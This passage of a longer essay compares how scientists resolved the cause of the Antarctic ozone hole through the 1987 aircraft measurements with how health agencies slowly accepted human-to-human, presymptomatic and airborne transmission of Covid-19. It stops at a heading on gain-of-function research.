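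### How chlorine destroys ozone over Antarctica

The reactions that Molina and Rowland described in 1974 need free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at the altitude of the ozone hole. In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rolando Garcia, Rowland and Donald Wuebbles proposed that reactions on cloud particles were the missing step, and other chemists soon worked out how chlorine could destroy ozone without free oxygen.

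1. Ultraviolet light breaks up CFCs in the upper stratosphere. Most of the freed chlorine soon reacts with methane or nitrogen dioxide, and ends up in hydrogen chloride (HCl) or chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Chemists call these compounds reservoirs, because they store chlorine without harming ozone.
2. In winter, strong winds circle Antarctica and keep out warmer air. Inside this polar vortex the temperature drops below about −80 °C, and thin clouds of nitric acid and ice form.
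3. On the surface of the cloud particles, the two reservoirs react with each other: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃. In open air this reaction is very slow. The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes, while the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the ice. As the larger particles sink they carry nitrogen away, which leaves little nitrogen dioxide to put the chlorine back into storage.
4. When the sun returns at the end of winter, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms. Each atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and forms chlorine monoxide: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
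5. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide join, and sunlight splits the pair. After one more step both chlorine atoms are free to attack again. The net result is that two molecules of ozone become three of ordinary oxygen: 2 O₃ → 3 O₂.
6. In late spring the vortex breaks up, air from further north flows in and the hole fills.

This sequence explains why the hole appears over Antarctica, where the stratosphere is coldest, and why it appears in spring, when there is sunlight but the vortex has not yet broken up. It also explains why earlier models had not predicted the hole, since they included only reactions between gases. But the theory was built to explain these facts, so fitting them did not test it, and the meteorologists could also account for the place and the season.

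### The test that half worked

In August 1986 Solomon led an expedition to McMurdo, the American base in Antarctica, to measure the gases overhead. Its results contradicted the solar theory, which required high levels of nitrogen dioxide inside the hole. Solomon told Zurer that the levels there were the lowest the team had observed anywhere in the world. Balloons showed ozone disappearing between about 12 and 20 kilometres, far below the height the theory had predicted. By the following summer nearly everyone in the field had abandoned the theory as an explanation of the hole. Shanklin thought they could have done so earlier, since the Halley Bay series covered more than one solar cycle and showed no earlier hole.

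The same expedition did not settle the dispute between chemists and meteorologists, although it produced evidence that seemed to favour one side. David Hofmann's group at the University of Wyoming found that fine particles in the hole were sinking, so the air could hardly be rising. Jerry Mahlman, who directed a laboratory at NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, replied that the particles sink through the air under their own weight and so do not show which way the air is moving. This was a fair objection to the auxiliary assumption that the particles move with the air.

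Nitrous oxide should have been a better guide to whether air was rising, because a gas moves with the air around it. A group from Stony Brook, in New York, first reported surprisingly little nitrous oxide in the hole, which was evidence against rising air. The group then re-examined the data and raised the figure. After that, some critics also distrusted the group's earlier measurement of very high chlorine monoxide levels.

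The McMurdo instruments had been chosen to test the chemistry. They "were in one place looking up", as the modeller Dak Sze told Zurer, and could reveal little about how air moved across the continent. Zurer reports that supporters of the competing theories shouted at each other at a meeting in June 1987.

### The 1987 flights

NASA had by then arranged to send aircraft into the hole. The planning document listed the measurements that would distinguish between the explanations, with the reason for each. Chlorine monoxide came first, because it was involved in every proposed chain of reactions by which chlorine could destroy ozone. Nitrous oxide and two CFCs would trace the air's movement, and Mahlman's objection to particles did not apply to these gases. They come from the ground and break down high in the stratosphere, so air that has risen recently contains a lot of them.

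The two aircraft flew from Punta Arenas, at the southern tip of Chile. One was an ER-2, a version of the U-2 spy plane, which carried one pilot and 14 experiments to about 18.5 kilometres, well inside the hole. The other was a converted DC-8 airliner, which flew lower but further, observing the hole from below. *The 1987 Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment* (Krueger, Ardanuy and colleagues, 1988) lists 12 flights by the ER-2 and 13 by the DC-8, excluding the journeys to and from Chile. Satellite data that had once taken nine months to process now reached the planners within hours, so they could send the aircraft to the right place.

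Adrian Tuck, the mission's project scientist, puts its cost at about $15 million. *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on* (Tuck, 2017) lists the Chemical Manufacturers Association among the funders, along with NASA, NOAA, the National Science Foundation and European weather services. The association had also supported the 1986 expedition. The industry helped pay for a test before it knew the result, which made the result harder to dismiss as the work of opponents.

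On 23 August the ER-2 flew south from Chile into the vortex. NOAA's *Research Overview* shows that chlorine monoxide rose sharply beyond about 65° south, while ozone stayed level. When the aircraft made the same crossing on 16 September, ozone fell steeply where chlorine monoxide rose.

The August flight is needed to interpret the more famous September one. Air inside the vortex differs from air outside in many ways, and if it had always contained more chlorine monoxide and less ozone, the September pattern could have come from two kinds of air meeting. But in August, the vortex air was already full of chlorine monoxide and still had its ozone. After a few weeks of sunlight, much of the ozone was gone. Hartmann and colleagues add that by mid-September, where one gas increased, the other usually decreased, over short distances as well as long ones, which a broad difference between air masses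 would not explain.

The other measurements also supported the chlorine explanation. Chlorine monoxide was more than 100 times as abundant in the hole as in the middle latitudes. Nitrogen compounds were scarce, as they had been in 1986. Nitrous oxide and the two CFCs remained steady through September while ozone declined, so air from below could not have been replacing the ozone on any large scale, as the meteorologists' theory required.

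The chlorine explanation still had gaps. The measured chlorine monoxide was enough to destroy ozone at the observed rate only if chemists were right about how pairs of chlorine monoxide molecules form and split, and the laboratory work on this was unfinished. Hartmann and colleagues could not explain why chlorine monoxide was so much scarcer a few kilometres lower down, where ozone had also fallen. They also could not fully explain why the ozone decline had accelerated so suddenly at the end of the 1970s, even though chlorine had increased gradually. One possibility was that destruction starts only when chlorine passes a threshold set by the amount of nitrogen.

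None of these gaps revived the rival theories. The panel that wrote the chapter included Solomon, but also Mahlman and Schoeberl, who months before had defended the meteorological explanation in the press. The panel concluded that the movement of air was unlikely to have contributed much to the decline and that the evidence strongly suggested that chlorine played a part. A joint text does not show what each member privately believed, but some of them had signed a conclusion that went against the theory they had championed, less than a year after the shouting in June.

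The meteorologists had been wrong about where the ozone went but right about the importance of the vortex, which made the result easier to accept. According to the chapter, the weather provided the cold, the clouds and the isolation of the air, without which the chlorine would have stayed in its reservoirs. Tuck, a specialist in air movements, had told Zurer before the flights that both chemistry and circulation probably played a role.

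### Whether the hole produced the Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, the day of the ER-2's most important flight. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The delegates acted before scientists had agreed on the cause of the hole. A month earlier, Robert Watson, the NASA scientist in charge of the research programme, had told Zurer, "We don't know if it's chemistry, we don't know if it's dynamics."

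The results of the flights cannot have had much impact on the Montreal meeting, although Tuck writes that they "had an immediate impact" on it. The last flights took place after the delegates had gone home, and the scientists had planned to spend the end of September working out what their data meant. They presented the results in full at a symposium in May 1988 and published them in 1989. News of high chlorine monoxide on the August flights may have reached some delegates informally, but by then governments had been negotiating for nine months. Tuck also claims that the results influenced later hearings in Congress, which is much more plausible.

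It is harder to tell whether the hole itself influenced the treaty, because the delegates had known about it for two years. Bhartia and McPeters doubt that it did so directly. Plans to limit CFCs had begun earlier, and they think the hole made the public and policy makers more willing to accept the phase-out that followed. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, goes further in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). By his account, the negotiators acted on forecasts of worldwide ozone loss when no one had measured any damage that could be firmly attributed to CFCs, and they did not discuss the hole, which was still unexplained.

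Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) also gives the hole little direct influence. It stresses a 1986 international scientific assessment, which gave governments a common set of forecasts and made it difficult for any of them to rely on its own favourite study. The United States had asked for cuts of up to 95% and the European Community wanted little more than a freeze. After hard bargaining, they settled on a 50% cut.

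Two other scholars think this underrates the hole's influence. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin accepts that the delegates formally set the hole aside, but argues that it changed what seemed reasonable to them, because it was harder to insist on waiting for proof once ozone had collapsed somewhere without warning. Reiner Grundmann, in *Transnational Environmental Policy* (2001), gives the hole an even larger role, as a vivid public image of the danger. He emphasises that the treaty came before a scientific consensus and so cannot have resulted from one.

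These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Benedick attended the negotiations and is a good source on what the delegates discussed, but a weaker one on why ministers in a dozen capitals had sent them with instructions to agree. Litfin and Grundmann think the hole influenced those instructions. No one can test whether the 1987 treaty would have been agreed without the hole, but the record does rule out the simple story in which scientists found it, proved that CFCs had caused it and so persuaded governments to act. AI Impacts is right to connect the discovery with the treaty only if the discovery led to the treaty by causing alarm while experts still disagreed about the cause of the hole.

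The evidence from the flights influenced later agreements. In London in 1990, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. By then, the scientific camps had accepted the cause that governments were responding to.

### DuPont's reversal

In February 1988 three US senators wrote to DuPont to remind it of its 1975 promise. On 4 March the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the scientific evidence did not point to the need for dramatic cuts in emissions. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

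Between those dates, on 15 March, the Ozone Trends Panel released its findings. The assessment included the chapter by Hartmann and colleagues, and more than 100 scientists had taken part, among them Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont. The panel attributed the Antarctic hole mainly to chlorine from human sources. It also reported that, after allowing for natural cycles, ozone over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3% from 1969 to 1986.

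That second finding had been much harder to establish than the hole. The satellite's readings had drifted from those of ground instruments by about 0.4% a year, or 3.6% over nine years, which was more than the loss the panel was trying to measure. Earlier reports of a large worldwide decline had rested partly on this error. The panel corrected the satellite readings against the ground stations, then checked the stations' own records and removed sudden jumps caused by recalibration. The corrected loss was smaller than some scientists had announced, but a company could no longer blame it on a faulty instrument.

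The timing suggests that DuPont gave up CFCs because of the evidence. Many people have preferred a commercial explanation, that the company had something better to sell. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe make a careful case for it in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue and had become a low-margin product that many firms could make. Substitutes would be hard to develop, and a ban would guarantee a market for the firms that had them first.

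DuPont did not have cheap substitutes ready, contrary to a popular form of this argument. The company had cut back its research on them around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it only in 1986. The main replacement for refrigerators, HFC-134a, cost several times as much as the CFC it replaced. Some industries did find cheaper methods. Electronics firms, for instance, found they could save money by cleaning circuit boards with water or not cleaning them at all. But firms mostly discovered these savings after the treaty had obliged them to look for alternatives, so the savings help explain why the phase-out went faster than planned, but not why anyone agreed to it.

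The commercial account also doesn't explain the date. The treaty was already six months old on 4 March, and any profits DuPont could expect from it were as visible then as on 24 March. The main change between those dates was the panel's report. It may have convinced DuPont's managers that CFCs were dangerous, or that governments would soon tighten the treaty and it was wise to act before the law required it. The sequence of events fits both explanations. The low value of the CFC business probably made either conclusion easier to reach, and a firm that depended entirely on CFCs might have demanded more proof.

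DuPont had never said what would count as reputable evidence under its 1975 promise, so it could reply on 4 March that the standard had not been met, although the findings from the flights had been circulating for months. The senators could still hold the company to the promise because it had made it in public.

### Those who stayed unconvinced

Even after this result, the physicist Fred Singer continued to question the link between CFCs and ozone loss. Dixy Lee Ray, a former governor of Washington State, argued in *Trashing the Planet* (1990) that volcanoes put far more chlorine into the air than CFCs do. In September 1995 several witnesses disputed the science at a US House subcommittee hearing, and some members of Congress were trying to repeal or delay the American phase-out. The following month Molina, Rowland and the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their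 work on ozone.

The volcano argument had a testable weakness. Volcanoes emit chlorine mostly as hydrogen chloride, which dissolves in water, so rain removes most of it before it can reach the stratosphere. CFCs do not dissolve in water, and they also contain fluorine, which forms hydrogen fluoride when they break up in the stratosphere. If CFCs were the main source of stratospheric chlorine, chlorine and hydrogen fluoride should increase together in proportions consistent with CFC production. In 1996 James Russell and colleagues reported satellite measurements that matched this expectation.

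That measurement could also distinguish between the rival explanations, but it changed few minds among the remaining opponents. In 1987, the meteorologists Mahlman and Schoeberl had a rival theory that predicted what the aircraft should find, and they helped interpret the flight data. The later critics, by contrast, had not committed themselves to any result in advance, and mostly objected to regulation and to the scientists who supported it. By the mid-1990s their doubts had little effect on the treaty, because the manufacturers had already changed sides.

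### The ozone layer since

Levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000. The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that they have since fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the ozone hole. WMO and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. In their 2022 assessment, they expected ozone to return to its 1980 values by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries keep to current policies. The full text of the next assessment will appear at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

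Single years remain a poor guide to this recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, and its greatest ozone shortfall was more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, which formed because atmospheric waves from below were weak in August and September. The meteorologists of the 1980s had pointed to the same waves. A large hole in one year is about as likely whether the treaty is working or failing, so judging the treaty also requires measuring chlorine. NASA's Paul Newman estimates that the 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 level.

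## Covid-19 transmission: a dispute over what counts as proof

Specialists on the spread of Covid-19 had no shared test, whereas the chemists and meteorologists who disagreed about the ozone hole both accepted that measuring a few gases from an aircraft would be a fair one. From January 2020, the Covid-19 specialists had to decide whether the virus passed between people, whether people without symptoms could pass it on, and whether it travelled through the air. Health authorities accepted spread between people within days of publicly doubting it, spread without symptoms within months, and airborne spread after more than a year.

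### Spread between people

On 14 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote on Twitter that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission". Officials in Wuhan had reported 41 cases, many in people who had worked or shopped at one seafood market, so animals there might have infected each of them separately. The same day, the WHO epidemiologist Maria Van Kerkhove told reporters that limited spread between people was possible, especially within families. The statements were compatible, since such spread could be possible without clear evidence of it, but a reader could easily take the tweet to mean that the virus did not spread between people.

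Doctors in Shenzhen, hundreds of kilometres from Wuhan, already had better evidence. From 10 January they examined a family, six of whom had visited Wuhan over the New Year. Jasper Chan and colleagues described the cluster in *The Lancet*. Five of the six had caught the virus, though none had been to a market or had contact with animals in Wuhan. A seventh relative, who had stayed in Shenzhen, caught it after several days with the others. An animal source in Wuhan could hardly explain the seventh case, which was to be expected if the virus spread between people.

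On 20 January, Zhong Nanshan, who led the Chinese government's expert team, confirmed on state television that the virus was spreading between people. He cited patients in Guangdong who had never been to Wuhan, and 14 health workers who had caught the virus from one patient. The *Lancet* article appeared four days later, on 24 January. Yuen Kwok-yung, a senior author, was also a member of Zhong's team.

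After that, hardly any specialist disputed that the virus spread between people. No camp had a rival theory to defend, and everyone agreed on what would count as proof. The delay had more to do with access to the evidence. The Associated Press later reported that China's top health official had told colleagues in a confidential teleconference on 14 January that clusters of cases suggested human-to-human transmission. A study of the first 425 confirmed patients in Wuhan found signs of such transmission dating from the middle of December.

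### Spread without symptoms

On 30 January Camilla Rothe and colleagues, doctors in Munich, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a visitor from Shanghai had infected a German businessman before she felt ill. Her symptoms began on her flight home. If they were right, checking travellers for fever would miss many carriers.

Within days, *Science* reported that the doctors had not spoken to the woman before publishing and had relied on what her German colleagues remembered. When health officials telephoned her, she said she had felt tired, had aching muscles and taken a fever-lowering drug during her stay. Critics called the doctors' report flawed, and the WHO continued to describe spread without symptoms as rare.

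The critics were right about the patient's symptoms, but the correction mattered less than it seemed, because screening fails just as badly when carriers' symptoms are too mild to notice. The investigators who later traced all 16 cases in the German cluster also concluded that at least one person, and possibly six, had passed on the virus before feeling ill. One employee apparently caught it from a colleague at the next canteen table who turned round to ask for the salt.

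Better evidence came from a nursing home near Seattle in March. Melissa Arons and colleagues tested 76 residents, whether or not they felt ill, and 48 had the virus. Of these, 27 had no symptoms when tested, and 24 of the 27 developed them later. The researchers grew live virus from 17 of 24 samples taken before symptoms began. Because this evidence did not depend on anyone's memory, it answered the objection to the Munich report. In early April the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth masks for the public, citing spread from people without symptoms.

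The share of transmission from people without symptoms took longer to settle. In June 2020 Van Kerkhove called such transmission "very rare", then explained the next day that she had meant people who never develop symptoms, not those who develop them later. In a CDC model published in January 2021, 59% of transmission came from people without symptoms: 35% from those who later developed them and 24% from those who never did. These figures depend on assumptions about how infectious each group is, so they are much less certain than the finding that people without symptoms can transmit the virus.

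### Droplets, aerosols and the 5-micrometre boundary

The salt-shaker infection could have happened by touch, spray or inhalation, and specialists disagreed for much longer about which route mattered. People release fluid particles of many sizes when they breathe, talk and cough. Large ones, called droplets, travel a short distance and can land in someone's eyes, nose or mouth. Small ones, called aerosols, float, and other people inhale them. For droplet diseases, hospital staff wear surgical masks and keep their distance. For airborne diseases, they need closely fitting respirators, such as the American N95 or the European FFP3, and ideally rooms whose air does not leak into the corridor.

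Health agencies wrongly taught that any particle larger than 5 micrometres (five thousandths of a millimetre) fell to the ground within one or two metres. In still air, a small particle's falling speed grows with the square of its diameter, so a 5-micrometre particle takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres, while a 100-micrometre particle takes about five seconds. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues put the true boundary at 60 to 100 micrometres, depending on conditions, in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (2022). The engineer William Wells had published roughly the same figure in 1934.

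The 5-micrometre figure came from research on tuberculosis. Wells, Richard Riley and Cretyl Mills piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years, and about three animals a month caught the disease. None did in a control group whose air had passed under ultraviolet light. Their 1962 result made tuberculosis the first important natural disease that modern medicine accepted as airborne. The bacterium has to reach the deepest part of the lung to infect, and only particles smaller than about 5 micrometres get that far. Jimenez and colleagues report that later writers confused this size with the size above which particles fall quickly.

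They trace a second error to Charles Chapin, an American health official whose 1910 book persuaded the profession that most infections spread by contact or at close range. Chapin thought there was no good evidence that common diseases spread through the air, and felt justified in discarding the idea. He also worried that people who feared the air would not bother to wash their hands. His successors took the fact that people mostly infect those close to them as proof that droplets carry disease.

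But aerosols are also densest near the mouth and thin out with distance, as cigarette smoke does. Infection at close range is therefore about equally probable under either theory (a likelihood ratio near 1). The epidemiologist Alexander Langmuir and colleagues missed this when they found less disease in military barracks where beds were less crowded and took that as support for droplet spread.

Jimenez and colleagues are partisans in this dispute. Several of them led the campaign to have Covid-19 recognised as airborne, and their history has clear heroes and obstacles. But the physics can be checked independently of them, and it shows that one camp began the pandemic with a false background assumption about which particles float.

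### The choir and the restaurant

On 28 March 2020 the WHO announced on Twitter, "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT AIRBORNE", and called claims to the contrary misinformation. It made an exception for certain medical procedures, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe.

By then, an outbreak in Washington State had raised doubts. On 10 March, 61 members of the Skagit Valley Chorale rehearsed for two and a half hours, including one who had what seemed to be a cold. County health officials later counted 32 confirmed and 20 probable cases among the other 60, a rate of 53%, or 87% with the probable cases included. Three people went to hospital and two died. The singers had avoided handshakes and used hand sanitiser, but they had also sat close together, shared snacks and stacked chairs.

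The officials thought that sitting close together and singing had both helped the virus spread, but they left open whether droplets or aerosols had carried it. A team of engineers and aerosol scientists led by Shelly Miller argued that neither spray nor touch could easily have infected so many people, and that shared air was the most likely explanation. The team estimated how much virus the singer with the cold had breathed out, but the calculation assumed airborne spread, so it could not test that assumption.

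Both groups assumed a single source. In 2023 Christopher Axon and colleagues compared the dates on which the singers fell ill with the known incubation period and concluded that a single source was extremely unlikely. If several people had brought the virus to the rehearsal, or caught it before then, the outbreak would be much weaker evidence that the virus spread through the air across the room.

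Specialists also interpreted an outbreak at a Guangzhou restaurant in two ways. Ten people from three families caught the virus after eating at neighbouring tables in January 2020. The first team to report on it concluded that the air conditioner had driven droplets from one table to the next. Yuguo Li and colleagues then measured the ventilation, found that the restaurant had almost no fresh air, and attributed the cases to aerosols. The two teams agreed that the air had carried the virus, and differed mainly over what to call the particles and whether they could accumulate in the room.

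### The appeal of July 2020 and the reply

In early April 2020 the physicist Lidia Morawska and a group of other experts urged the WHO to take airborne spread seriously. The WHO met with them but did not change its advice. In July Morawska and the environmental health researcher Donald Milton published an appeal, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, with the support of 239 scientists. They argued that exhaled aerosols were a real risk beyond one or two metres, and that washing hands and keeping apart were not enough. They asked for better ventilation, air filters and less crowding indoors. They conceded that the evidence was incomplete, but argued that the evidence for droplets and surfaces was incomplete too and that most of these precautions were cheap.

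Michael Klompas, Meghan Baker and Chanu Rhee, infection-control specialists at Harvard, replied in the medical journal *JAMA* a week later. They accepted that people emit aerosols containing the virus, but thought this did not show that aerosols caused much disease. Each patient infected about two or three others, as in influenza, whereas a patient with measles can infect as many as 18. Only about 5% of patients' close contacts caught the virus, though the rate was higher within households. Fewer than 3% of hospital staff caught it after unknowingly caring for an infected patient while wearing a surgical mask or no mask. They argued that either it took a great deal of virus to infect someone or aerosols were not the main route. They did not rule out occasional airborne spread, especially in badly ventilated rooms.

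The argument that Covid-19 was not contagious enough to be airborne assumed that an airborne disease would spread as readily as measles. Jimenez and colleagues point out that tuberculosis is airborne but less contagious than Covid-19, so a low rate of spread cannot rule out airborne transmission. The rate is also an average. If most patients emit little virus and a few emit a great deal, most contacts will escape infection, but one patient will occasionally infect many people at once, such as members of a choir.

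### Two standards of proof

Infection-control specialists usually settle questions about treatment and protection with randomised trials. A large trial published in 2019 had found that influenza was about as common among American health workers who wore N95 respirators (8.2%) as among those who wore surgical masks (7.2%). Many specialists took such results to mean that aerosols mattered little. They also wanted researchers to show that air carried Covid-19 by growing live virus from air samples. This was reasonable, because genetic tests detect fragments of dead virus that cannot infect anyone.

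Carl Heneghan and colleagues applied this standard in a WHO-commissioned review published in March 2021. They judged the 67 original studies they found to be of low quality and said the lack of recoverable live virus prevented any firm conclusion about airborne spread. Jimenez and colleagues object that the review team included no aerosol scientists. They also note that nobody had grown live tuberculosis bacteria, measles virus or chickenpox virus from room air, although doctors accept that all three diseases are airborne.

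How much a failed culture proves depends on the sampler, and many samplers damage the virus as they collect it. Suppose a sampler recovers live virus in one attempt in 20 when people in the room are catching the disease from the air, and never otherwise. Each failure would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95, and ten independent failures would reduce the odds of airborne spread by only about 40%. A single success would be nearly decisive. John Lednicky's group in Florida reported such a success in August 2020, using a gentler sampler up to 4.8 metres from hospital patients.

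Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues answered the review in *The Lancet* in April 2021 with *Ten scientific reasons in support of airborne transmission of SARS-CoV-2*. Five concerned where people caught the virus:

- Single events infected large numbers of people.
- People in neighbouring hotel rooms infected each other without meeting.
- Many carriers were not coughing or sneezing.
- The virus spread much more indoors than outdoors, and less where ventilation was good.
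- Hospital staff fell ill despite precautions against droplets.

Three more reasons came from physical evidence. Researchers had found live virus in the air and traces of the virus in hospital filters and ducts, and caged animals had infected others connected to them only by an air duct. The remaining two reasons were that no study had refuted airborne spread and that the evidence for other routes was thin.

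Greenhalgh and colleagues combined evidence that Heneghan and colleagues had graded study by study. If five independent observations are each three times as probable when the virus is airborne as when it is not, they multiply the odds of airborne transmission by 3⁵, or 243. A reviewer who sets aside each weak study misses this combined effect. However, the observations have to be independent, and several of Greenhalgh's ten lines of evidence were not, since a crowded, stuffy room also brings people close together. The lack of a refutation is only weak support for a claim unless someone has done a study that could have refuted it.

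Cases in quarantine hotels were much harder to explain away. In September 2020 a returning traveller in Christchurch, New Zealand, caught the virus from people in a nearby room. Officials first suspected the lid of a shared rubbish bin. Genetic sequencing then linked the infections, and security cameras showed that the guests had not met. The cameras also showed that, while staff were taking test samples in the doorways, one door opened less than a minute after the other closed. Aerosols, unlike droplets, could have stayed in the corridor air for that long.

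Infection from surfaces did not have to meet the same standard of proof as infection through the air. A literature review in the evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) considered infection from surfaces possible because researchers had found the virus's genetic material there. It added that nobody had demonstrated this route by itself in real life, because it could not be separated from other routes. Heneghan and colleagues had treated the same kind of genetic trace in air as inconclusive. In April 2021 the CDC put the chance of catching the virus from a contaminated surface at less than 1 in 10,000 per contact.

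Some defenders of the droplet explanation changed their minds. In 2021 Klompas and colleagues reported three hospital infections that occurred despite surgical masks. In two of them, the person infected had also worn eye protection or a mask that should have stopped droplets. Sequencing confirmed who had infected whom. Later that year Klompas, Baker and Rhee published a review with Milton, who had co-written the July appeal. They agreed that most exhaled particles are aerosols, and that people mostly infect others at close range because aerosols are most concentrated there. Both camps now accepted this explanation for close-range infection, which had once been used as evidence for droplets.

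### How the WHO changed its wording

The WHO moved towards the same position in small steps, and rarely drew attention to them.

| Date | What the WHO said about Covid-19 or about airborne disease in general |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Covid-19 is not airborne, except during certain medical procedures |
| July 2020 | Airborne spread is possible in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but droplets or surfaces could also explain such outbreaks |
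| November 2020 | Ventilation helps to control the virus |
| April 2021 | People can catch the virus by inhaling aerosols; the word "airborne" does not appear |
| December 2021 | Airborne spread matters at both short and long range |
| April 2024 | New terms for all diseases that spread through the air, with no size boundary |

The CDC followed a similar course. In September 2020 it posted a page accepting airborne spread, then removed it three days later. It did not clearly acknowledge inhalation as a main route of transmission until May 2021. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist, said when she left in 2022 that the organisation should have called the virus airborne much earlier.

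For the 2024 report, the WHO spent more than two years consulting specialists from several disciplines and public health agencies in Africa, China, Europe and the United States. The report replaces the terms "droplets" and "aerosols" with "infectious respiratory particles" of any size. People can be infected by inhaling these particles, which the report calls airborne transmission, or when the particles land directly on their mouth, nose or eyes. The report says that calling a disease airborne in this sense does not automatically require hospitals to take every airborne precaution.

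That last provision removed a major obstacle to agreement. Under the old rules, an infection-control specialist who called Covid-19 airborne was also telling hospitals to find respirators and special rooms for every patient. Because these measures were expensive, specialists had reason to demand more proof, as philosophers of inductive risk would expect. Advice to open windows required far less proof than advice to fit millions of people with respirators, but calling the virus airborne implied both.

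### Why it took so long

Jimenez and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to inherited doctrine. This explanation accounts for particular mistakes, such as the 5-micrometre boundary and the inference that spread through close contact meant spread by droplets. It also fits earlier delays without an emergency. Specialists took about 70 years to accept that measles and chickenpox are airborne, and did so only after outbreaks among people who had never shared a room with the source.

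According to a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), early guidance drew on the existing medical literature, and the best information at the time pointed to infection within about two metres. Susan Hopkins, chief medical adviser at the UK Health Security Agency, explained that identifying a dominant route did not mean ignoring the others. This is a fair defence of the guidance in early 2020, but it does not explain why the advice changed so little as evidence accumulated. Infection within two metres was also never good evidence for droplet transmission.

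Other countries drew different conclusions from similar evidence. By early March 2020, Japanese experts had noticed clusters forming in stuffy, crowded rooms, and the government was warning people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact. The data available in February and March were therefore enough to prompt sensible advice. But Japan's advice cost little and did not require respirators, so the example also fits the view that cost held others back.

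Professional divisions made the doctrine harder to correct. Aerosol scientists were mostly physicists, chemists and engineers, while doctors and nurses dominated the committees that wrote hospital guidance. In Britain, the physician Barry Jones told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that a modelling group had advised the government's main scientific committee, SAGE, on 14 April 2020 that the virus probably spread by aerosols and that the size boundary between aerosols and droplets was 100 microns, not 5. Jones, an opponent of the hospital guidance who chaired a group campaigning for better protection, said the people who wrote it ignored this advice.

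Many health workers suspected that officials denied airborne spread because there were not enough respirators. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) confirms that protective equipment was very short at the start. But a shortage cannot explain why similar guidance continued after supplies had recovered, or why agencies were slow to recommend opening windows. It may have made it easier for officials to believe, in the first months, that the virus was not airborne.

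Cost remained a concern after the shortage ended. Jimenez and colleagues suggest that agencies feared the budgetary and legal consequences of calling a widespread virus airborne, and that some officials wanted to save face after publicly calling the idea misinformation. They offer little direct evidence of these motives beyond one adviser's private remark. Doctrine best explains how the error began, and the cost of precautions probably explains much of why it persisted in hospitals.

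### What is still disputed

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings have brought official opinion closer to the airborne camp. In March 2026 its *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary* called the initial hospital guidance flawed because it assumed the virus spread by contact and did not properly consider how far it "was also spread by airborne transmission". The first healthcare recommendation in the inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* is that future guidance should cover every plausible route until there is enough evidence to rule one out. It would also put experts in the science of transmission on the body that writes the guidance. The recommendation reverses the burden of proof that Chapin had placed on airborne transmission, though officials will still have to judge which routes are plausible and how much evidence is enough.

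Agreement on the cause has not settled what to do about it. In *‘Almost superhuman’ staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds*, an article for the British Medical Association, Tonkin (2026) reports that the inquiry found no conclusive evidence for giving FFP3 respirators to healthcare staff, which disappointed the association. Jones's group, the Covid-19 Airborne Transmission Alliance (CATA), sees the report as a vindication and says it recognises air as the dominant route. But CATA (2026) also calls the report "somewhat confusing" on masks and rejects Hopkins's claim that respirators protect no better than surgical masks.

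The main trial is consistent with both opinions. Mark Loeb and colleagues assigned 1,009 health workers in four countries to wear surgical masks or N95 respirators while caring for Covid-19 patients. The virus infected 10.5% of those with surgical masks and 9.3% of those with respirators. Given the statistical uncertainty, the risk with surgical masks could have been anywhere from 23% lower to 69% higher than with respirators. Staff could also catch the virus at home or in the canteen, where their assigned masks made no difference. Such infections make the two groups look alike even if respirators work well at the bedside. Laboratory tests show that a well-fitted respirator filters aerosols much better than a surgical mask, but they do not show how many infections this prevents on a busy ward.

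A few specialists also remain unconvinced about the routes of transmission. The inquiry's November 2025 report on government decisions described airborne spread as a major route, spread without symptoms as widespread and infection from surfaces as minimal. Tom Jefferson, who wrote the 2021 review with Heneghan and others, lists these findings under the heading "Transmitting uncertainty" in *Reflections on the Covid Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2025). In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025), he and Heneghan accuse the inquiry of accepting premises without considering alternative explanations. Most specialists now accept that people catch Covid-19 by inhaling it, but nobody has measured the precise share of infections from each route. At conversational distance, a person may inhale small particles while larger ones land on their face, and the resulting infection looks the same either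 way.

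## Gain-of-function research: one accident record, incompatible risk estimates

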